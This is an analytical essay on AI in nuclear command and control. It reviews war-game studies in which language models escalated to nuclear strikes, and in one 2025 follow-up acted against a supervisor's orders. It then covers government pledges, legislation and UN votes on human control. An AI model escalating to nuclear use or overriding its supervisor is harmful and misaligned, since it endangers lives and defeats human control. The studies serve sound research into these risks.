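The harm automation bias could do depends on what the machine recommends. Since 2023, researchers have put large language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how readily the models escalate a conflict.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having each play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten simulations that began peacefully, ten that began after an invasion and ten that began after a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes for about 7 per cent of its actions and once justified one with the words "We have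 it! Let's use it." For the four models that companies had trained this way, the share was between 0 and 0.21 per cent.

All those models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, which also produced nuclear strikes, some against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game, in which Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions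 that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side carried out tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited strikes related to the fighting, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland in 76 per cent. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
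|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that were accidents. Payne added a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from this rule, so only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model ever picked any of the eight available actions that involved some concession to the opponent.

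GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of ordinary games, in all games that players knew would end after ten rounds, and in 42.5 per cent of games where they could communicate. A president considering launch under attack also faces a deadline, although it comes from missiles in flight rather than the rules of a game.

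### Reading behaviour from a simulation

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The game described one of the leaders as an unpredictable risk-taker, and the citizens the models could lose existed only as words in a prompt. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an older hypothesis by the researcher John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted war games encourage nuclear use because they hide the human toll. If Emery is right, this kind of game causes some of the behaviour that looks like a trait of language models.

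The reported rates of nuclear use also depend on what researchers count. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

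Payne's 95 per cent is higher partly because it is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, and an average game contained about 31 separate decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include a strike. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the models, the rules and how each side provoked the other.

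Small changes in the set-up can also produce very different results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise one side in the last round of a board game. Only that side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. When their side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when also told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models tested escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, while a legal framing reduced escalation.

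In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They reran part of the game by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

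Their result shows that a model's aggression in one test is not fixed. But if an instruction of a few dozen words can make a model more peaceful, another can make it more warlike, and a staff officer in a crisis may not notice which kind they have written. A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of their crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

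Nuclear threats were far more common than nuclear use in that study, appearing in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. The models recommended a threat or a strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues did not have human experts answer the same questions for comparison.

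None of these studies can show what a military system would recommend, since it would have different instructions, data and safeguards, and probably a newer model. But they undermine the assumption that a language model would give consistent advice or be cautious by default. A system that recommends a nuclear threat one day and a diplomatic protest the next, given the same facts, is a problem even if a human makes every decision.

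### What the three governments have said

The United States has been the most open about wanting AI in its nuclear command. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as Kimball notes. Correll said their purpose was to analyse large streams of data. This makes US adoption sound more advanced than Scharre and Depp suggest when they judge that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon. But a headquarters can rely on AI for data analysis and office work without using it to warn the president of an attack, and it is unclear from Correll's statement how far Strategic Command has gone.

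The US promise to keep a human in the loop also covers "informing" the president's decisions, but it is unclear what the human must do at that stage. An analyst is in the loop whether they check a machine's summary against the raw data or only read it and pass it on.

Russia's May 2026 assurance and China's November 2025 assurance concern who makes the final launch decision, and both would allow extensive use of AI in warning and planning. Neither names a system or task from which AI would be excluded. Public statements are therefore much stronger evidence that the United States is in the three-way race Kimball describes than that Russia or China is.

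A pledge about nuclear command systems might also miss conventional military software that could inform a nuclear decision. The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to find targets and combine information from many sources. In the war against Iran, Kahn and colleagues write, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Maven is a tool for conventional war, but a president deciding whether a conventional conflict is about to turn nuclear would want to know what such tools had found. Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems, which would make it harder to draw a boundary between them.

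### The case for AI in warning

The false alarm of 1983 can also support the use of AI. Petrov had to judge the alarm false himself because the warning system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. A program trained on many examples of both might have recognised the reflection and not raised the alarm. Better software might also detect real launches sooner or combine readings faster, giving leaders more time to think. A ban on all AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear war if it left leaders with worse sensors and less time to decide.

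A ban would also end the Pentagon's work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but it would not stop an attacker from using AI to search for weaknesses. Even Kimball, who wants strict limits, would let algorithms help with early warning if they had no physical connection to launch authority.

Even with a better sensor, the duty officer would still need to be sceptical of alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites see 10,000 suspicious flashes a year and the software mistakes one for an attack. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and the system would always detect it, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would be one per century instead of one per year. That would be a large gain, but still only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. The officer should therefore still doubt an alarm, but would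 have had almost no practice in doing so and would have strong reason to trust a machine that so rarely gave false alarms.

Extra minutes are also valuable only if the president gets to use them. A military could instead use them to process more data or consider more targets, or it could expect an answer sooner. Kimball warns that faster processing permits a higher tempo of operations, which could weaken human oversight. Whether the president gains time would depend on procedures as much as on the software.

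The case for AI is much stronger for sensors than for advice. Engineers can test a program that recognises missiles on recordings of real rocket launches and many sunlit clouds. They have no comparable record of correct presidential decisions under nuclear attack, and Jensen and colleagues did not try to mark their models' answers right or wrong. A launch-only pledge would allow both uses of AI. A ban on all AI in NC3 would prevent the untestable advice, but it would also block sensor improvements that engineers can test.

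## The 2022 pledge by Washington, London and Paris, and the call on Moscow and Beijing

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. On paper, this goes further than a pledge that covers only launch decisions. The promise grew out of a narrower idea, and the three governments have never explained how much the broader version covers.

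### The commission's advice in 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the Pentagon to repeat this in its next review of nuclear policy and American diplomats to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

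The declaration would not have changed American practice, because a Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorisation. The commission hoped the declaration would reassure rivals who feared a surprise strike launched by American AI. The pledge would have covered only launch decisions. The commission did not want to keep AI out of the rest of the command system, and it favoured using AI for early warning and for checking one sensor's report against others.

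The commission wrote that joint commitments involving Russia and China "would not be verifiable" but could still be stabilising. It described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If that were right, an unverifiable promise would be worthless, because both sides would break it.

The commission's reasoning fits a different game, which theorists call an assurance game. In this game, a state wants a risky automatic system only if it thinks its rival is building one. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 4, automating alone at 3, both sides automating at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above two in three. A promise without inspection might persuade a government already close to that threshold to hold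 back, but it would do little to persuade one that starts from deep distrust.

The commission also conceded that some motives for automation do not depend on what a rival builds. Leaders might give a machine launch authority because they trust it more than their own officers to carry out the order, and a political agreement was unlikely to change their minds. Another such motive was the Soviet fear of a decapitation strike, which led to Perimeter.

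The commission was much less hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons in general. In a draft report quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, it predicted that Russian or Chinese commitments to such a ban "likely would be empty ones". The commission could hold both views because a nuclear pledge ruled out only a system that American policy already excluded, while a general ban would have taken away weapons the United States wanted.

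### Three texts in 2022

Britain acted first, promising in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The Arms Control Association notes that the strategy also strongly encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments. The wording allows for AI in the command system. The word "political" suggests that an elected leader, not just any officer, should be in control. But British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so political control "at all times" would have to include instructions left by a prime minister who may have died.

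The United States, Britain and France (the P3) then made the promise jointly in a working paper dated 29 July 2022, which they submitted to that August's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they said they would maintain "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. They described this as consistent with long-standing policy.

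The promise is the seventh of nine items in the paper's list of ways to reduce nuclear risks. The paper opens by condemning Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine", and a joint ministerial statement published by the UK Government repeated the accusation and drew attention to the paper. Moscow could hardly have signed such a document, whatever it thought of the seventh item, though the P3 said they were ready to work with others on measures the whole conference could endorse.

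In October the Pentagon followed the commission's advice and put the commitment into its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The promise therefore also covers orders to end nuclear strikes, such as recalling bombers already in the air.

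### What "informing and executing" covers

Neither the P3 pledge nor the American version mentions AI, so both cover fixed automatic triggers as well as learned models. Both also apply to the steps before a launch decision, starting with early warning. Suppose one program flags a possible missile launch in satellite data, a second combines that report with radar tracks, and a language model summarises the result for the president's emergency conference. A pledge limited to the launch itself would cover none of these programs, but the 2022 wording requires human control of each step that is critical to informing the president.

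The working paper does not define "critical", and the word is hard to apply. If the first program classifies a real missile as sunlit cloud, no officer may see the data. That step could matter more than any other, yet no staff could review every flash a satellite records. A strict reading would forbid the automatic filtering that warning systems already depend on. The P3 cannot have meant this, since they said their policy wasn't changing. They must have meant that humans would supervise the process at certain points, which each government can choose for itself.

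The word "informing" is just as open to interpretation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that leaders should examine the risks of AI outside the nuclear command system, in conventional sensors, intelligence systems and information networks. Its examples include Project Maven's image-recognition software and language models that help staff define a problem. If "informing" includes such systems, the promise covers much of the American military's software. If it includes only dedicated nuclear systems, a government could keep the promise and still let unexamined AI shape its leader's view.

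The two texts also describe the human role differently. "Control" suggests that a person can change or stop what the machine does, while "involvement" might mean only that someone is present. The American phrase "in the loop" seems stricter, but the Pentagon defined it for weapons, and it is not obvious what human authorisation would mean for a program that continuously sorts radar signals.

In the same list, the P3 also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options. The Pentagon placed its own promise directly after a passage on launch under attack. In that passage, it says that the United States keeps this option but does not rely on it, and that there would be time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". Neither text gives a minimum number of minutes. The estimate of under ten minutes still applies to a surprise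 attack, which may not be among those scenarios.

### The sentence that disappeared

The United States next tried to persuade countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the same language. On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes its sentence on nuclear weapons, which repeated the P3 promise almost word for word. The main change was that the declaration said what states "should" do, whereas the P3 had said what they "will" do.

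According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), no other country publicly signed this first version. American diplomats then negotiated a new text, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 with the endorsement of 32 states. By the following March, more than 50 had endorsed it. The new text omitted the nuclear sentence and every other mention of nuclear command and control.

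Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to endorse a document on how to use them responsibly. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from an outside analyst. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), by Steene and Jenks, comments on each measure in the final text but does not discuss the deletion, although Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop that text. The objection also did not prevent a summit in Seoul in September 2024 from adopting very similar wording in a non-binding document, which China did not sign, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports.

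Some of the remaining measures could still help with nuclear warning and advice, and they give an officer more guidance on handling a machine's warning than the deleted sentence did. The final declaration applies to military AI in general, which Steene and Jenks say includes decision support and the combining of intelligence data. Under it, states should train users to resist automation bias, a point missing from the February text. They should also have senior officials oversee systems whose failure would have serious consequences, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

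But they offer a rival no reassurance. The declaration is not legally binding, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. Under it, states should let their "relevant defense personnel" audit the development of their AI systems, and Steene and Jenks stress that this excludes outsiders.

Depp urged Washington to take the lost sentence to the P5 (the P3 plus Russia and China), whose officials meet regularly on nuclear matters. If Moscow and Beijing refused, the P3 could seek support from other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and press the two countries to agree. Depp expected resistance from Russia in particular, because it champions nuclear systems in which the extent of human control is unclear.

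### The call of May 2024

Five weeks later, Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, made the request in public. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he told an online briefing on 2 May that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, and that Britain and France had done the same. He added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." According to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, Dean called the commitment an extremely important norm and said that such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context".

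Dean asked for a declaratory pledge and did not propose a treaty or inspections. News reports summarised the request as a promise that only humans, never AI, would make decisions on nuclear weapons. Beijing or Moscow could have met that version with a pledge covering only launch decisions, without accepting the wider 2022 wording.

China's defence ministry did not immediately respond. Washington and Beijing were about to hold their first official talks on AI, and analysts quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* thought Beijing already agreed with the principle. China's UN ambassador had said in March that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. But Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group expected China to hesitate, because the United States would neither reduce its stockpile nor promise never to use nuclear weapons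 first. China agreed to a statement covering only launch decisions within about six months, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made their joint affirmation.

Russia made no such joint statement. Alex Brideau, also of Eurasia Group, had suggested that Moscow might keep its position ambiguous even if it had no plans to automate a launch, so that it could add the subject to a wider list of issues to negotiate with Washington. Russia's later comments on a UN resolution about military AI fit this explanation but do not prove it. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them.

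The objection may be convenient, but it has some merit against the P3 pledge, which does not define "human control and involvement". Russia's assurance to the 2026 review conference was equally vague, though it also mentioned strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders.

### What binds a president

An American president can abandon the 2022 promises by changing policy, so members of Congress have tried to write a firmer commitment into law. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not pass, would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A funding ban is practical because the Pentagon cannot build a launch system without money from Congress.

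Congress settled for a weaker provision, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section states as US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that there had previously been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode also says the section ensures that final authorisation stays under human control. The wording doesn't support that claim, because "should not" states a policy, and a court would struggle to find an enforceable duty in it.

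The section is also narrower than the 2022 pledge. It protects the human actions that carry out a president's decision, but not the information on which the decision rests. Encode says the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

A stricter rule came before Congress in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would flatly prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Because the ban includes autonomy, it would cover even a simple automatic trigger that doesn't use AI. The word "detonation" would matter for a weapon like Poseidon, which might explode long after its release.

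The committee's Republican majority accepted a text on military AI taken mostly from a Democratic bill. The text left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but its announcement does not list the provisions or indicate whether the nuclear ban survived.

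The table compares the American commitments, including the Senate committee's proposal.

| Text | What it covers | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| P3 working paper, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | A change of policy by the president |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | A change of policy by the president |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Human action in executing the president's decisions | A new act of Congress, though a president could disregard it without an obvious penalty |
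| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | A new act of Congress, if the ban becomes law |

Even a flat ban could face a claim that Congress was intruding on the president's powers as commander-in-chief. The ban would have the most effect years before a crisis, when the Pentagon asked for money and companies bid for contracts. None of these texts would stop a president from ordering a launch on a machine's recommendation.

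### The restatement of May 2026

Donald Trump's administration kept the pledge while loosening other limits on military AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. What Congress has forbidden matters more under a policy that allows any lawful use, and section 1638 forbids very little on nuclear launch.

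In June Trump told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. According to *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a Washington Examiner article, the updated directive was to ensure that AI respects the chain of command.

In its May report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, issued between these two orders, the administration said the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, and a Republican administration had indeed repeated a Democratic one's promise, including the word "informing".

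The 2022 text, however, required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, and the 2026 text drops the words "all actions critical to". Under the older wording, a program that filters satellite data needs human control if its work is critical. An administration could argue that the newer wording requires only a single officer to brief the president. The drafters may have cut the phrase only to shorten the sentence.

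## Votes at the United Nations and in treaty conferences

The Trump administration had used the longer wording only months earlier. On 31 October 2025, it joined Britain and France in a statement telling a United Nations committee that they would keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), mainly explained their votes that day, including one against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems.

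The repetition makes it more likely that the shorter sentence of May 2026 was loosely drafted, though the policy could have changed in between. The vote matters more because it put all nine nuclear-armed states on record about the same text, and none supported it.

### What the Assembly demanded

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on disarmament are not legally binding. The Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about AI in nuclear command, and it later introduced a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, co-sponsored it, and none of the sixteen sponsors has nuclear weapons.

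The full UN General Assembly adopted the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies promising that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments, voluntarily, how they carry out these policies. It calls for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. It also puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the 2026 session, where any state could propose a follow-up text.

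The resolution's demand applies to command systems as a whole, including each radar filter and radio relay, so it covers more than a launch-only pledge or the P3 promise about "critical" actions. It also applies whether or not a system uses AI, so it would cover the automatic mode that Perimeter reportedly has. But the Assembly did not define "oversight", which might mean only that a supervisor is on duty. The resolution provides for no inspections. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico assured delegates that the resolution would create no new process and would not affect the budget.

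In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also notes Britain and France's broader promise but does not mention that the United States made the same promise.

Three of the four operative paragraphs contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which lets governments ask for human control without legitimising the weapons. Zimbabwe (2025), for example, said it supported the resolution "not as a license" for any use or threat of use. According to Depp, the American declaration lost its sentence on nuclear weapons in 2023 because of the objection that it would legitimise them.

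### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the United States, Britain, France and Russia had asked for votes on the text. Delegates voted separately on two paragraphs, one describing technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunction, intrusion and false output, and the other putting the subject on the 2026 agenda. The table gives the committee votes from the official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

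| State | AI's technical weaknesses | Return to the subject in 2026 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
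| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |

Each of the nine nuclear-armed states voted the same way on the whole text in December as it had before. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the same six nuclear-armed states as voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining.

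Alliances explain most of the other abstentions. In the committee, 31 of the 44 abstentions came from the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own and from Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection. Australia, another American ally, voted in favour, and its delegate called the resolution an important "demand signal" for human control. But with few exceptions, governments that depend on nuclear weapons, their own or an ally's, did not support the resolution. The result therefore reflects attitudes to nuclear weapons at least as much as attitudes to AI.

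### Reasons for opposing or abstaining

The United States, Britain and France voted against the text, although it was close to their own pledge. Their only stated reason was that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament and risk reduction, such as better verification. It omits the argument that AI could improve warning sensors.

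Japan abstained on the resolution because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland made similar complaints but voted in favour.

All three governments opposed the agenda paragraph, which only provided for another discussion and had no bearing on AI's benefits. This suggests a broader objection. They may not have wanted the General Assembly, where non-nuclear states have a large majority, to debate their command systems every year. They also had reason to dislike a demand that lacked the word "critical" and came with a request for details of implementation. These motives are inferred from the text and the votes, since the governments' statement mentions none of them.

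According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate also complained more generally on 3 November that the obstacle to disarmament was Russia and China's failure to engage in meaningful arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate noted that Russia had tested Poseidon while the committee was in session, and asked sponsors to bring their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years.

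The United States also voted against a wider resolution on military AI, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States argued the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Britain, France and China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained on it, so their reservations seem to concern the nuclear text specifically.

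China's reasons for abstaining on the nuclear resolution resembled those of the other nuclear-armed states, according to RSIS. Pakistan argued that the resolution did not cover nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, or account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Mexico had already softened its draft during the consultations. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

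### Russia's position

Russia set out its general view of military AI in December 2024, in comments on an earlier UN resolution. It accepted human control as a constraint but objected to terms such as "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association, using an unofficial machine translation, reports that Russia also named several ways to exercise control and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force.

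Responsibility is a weaker test than control, because a leader who switches on an automatic system could be responsible for everything it does afterwards without having made the later decisions.

Russia also wanted to keep the terms "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" out of international agreements. A system is traceable if investigators can reconstruct how it reached a result, and explainable if people can understand why it reached that result. These terms need definitions, but engineers can at least partly test for such qualities, and an agreement that left all of them out would give an inspector very little to examine.

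On 30 October 2025, the day before the committee voted, Russia explained why it would oppose Mexico's draft. Its delegate said that separating AI in nuclear command from the broader subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that such sensitive matters were mainly for nuclear-armed states to discuss. The delegate also called the initiative premature because governments had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and said that any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

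The point about definitions has some support among governments that voted for the resolution. Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, because it seemed to confuse the general faults of computers with those specific to AI. Switzerland also thought the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

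Russia's conclusion is harder to defend. The resolution called for governments to develop common understandings, through which they might agree on definitions, and Russia voted against even keeping the subject on the agenda. It would rather hold such talks among nuclear-armed states, which own the systems, but as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major ones on how to put human control into practice.

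Russia then made its own declaration, stating in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role". It also promised strict oversight by the country's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with Perimeter. Once the bunker had lost contact with the leaders, their oversight would be the preliminary command they had given earlier.

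Russia is willing to use the General Assembly for other AI questions. In November 2026, Kommersant reported, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the governance of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which excludes military uses, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. A vague definition of AI matters less in a broad text on civilian technology than in a security commitment, but Russia evidently does not think every resolution on AI must wait for an agreed definition.

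Russia and the United States also cast the only votes against a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The committee approved it by 167 to 2, with China in favour, and the group is due to hold its first meeting in 2027. Russia argued that nobody should design verification tools before knowing which agreement they would serve, and said it would neither take part nor accept the results. The United States said it shared the goal but objected to the cost and the process. The group will study disarmament, not AI, but the vote shows that both governments are reluctant to have outsiders work on verification methods.

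### The military AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at summits outside the United Nations. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that echoed the P3 pledge, but China did not (GZERO Media, 2024). The blueprint describes human control of nuclear decisions as "especially crucial". The Arms Control Association lists four nuclear-armed states as endorsers: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

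Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed human control in narrower terms. China may therefore have objected to the blueprint's coverage of "informing" a decision rather than to the basic principle, or it may have preferred to deal directly with Washington. Both the wording and the setting differed, so comparing the two occasions can't show which mattered more.

Pakistan's endorsement is notable because the country is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not take part in the P3 pledge. Pakistan has also told the United Nations that it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It later abstained on resolution 80/23, which shows that a government can accept the principle without voting for a particular text.

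The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China joined its declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China attended, and its delegation explained a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Of the three governments, only the United States had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, under Biden. Under Trump it stayed out of the next declaration, the same reversal it had made on the wider UN resolution.

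### The two treaty conferences

A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have produced a statement on AI with the agreement of the United States, Russia and China, which the Assembly could not. All three belong to the treaty, and its review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus.

In national reports to the 2026 conference, the United States and Russia gave assurances about human control, and France referred to the 2022 pledge under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". The three texts are compatible, but they don't share a definition or cover the same steps. The conference failed in May, so they remain separate national statements.

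The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons issued an appeal on 4 December 2026. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 parties and 95 signatories, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. In their October 2025 statement, the United States, Britain and France rejected any argument that the treaty contributes to customary international law, the rules arising from what states consistently do and accept as law. An appeal from the treaty's parties can keep the issue in public view, but it does not commit the governments that would have to change their command systems.

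### Whether the votes build a norm

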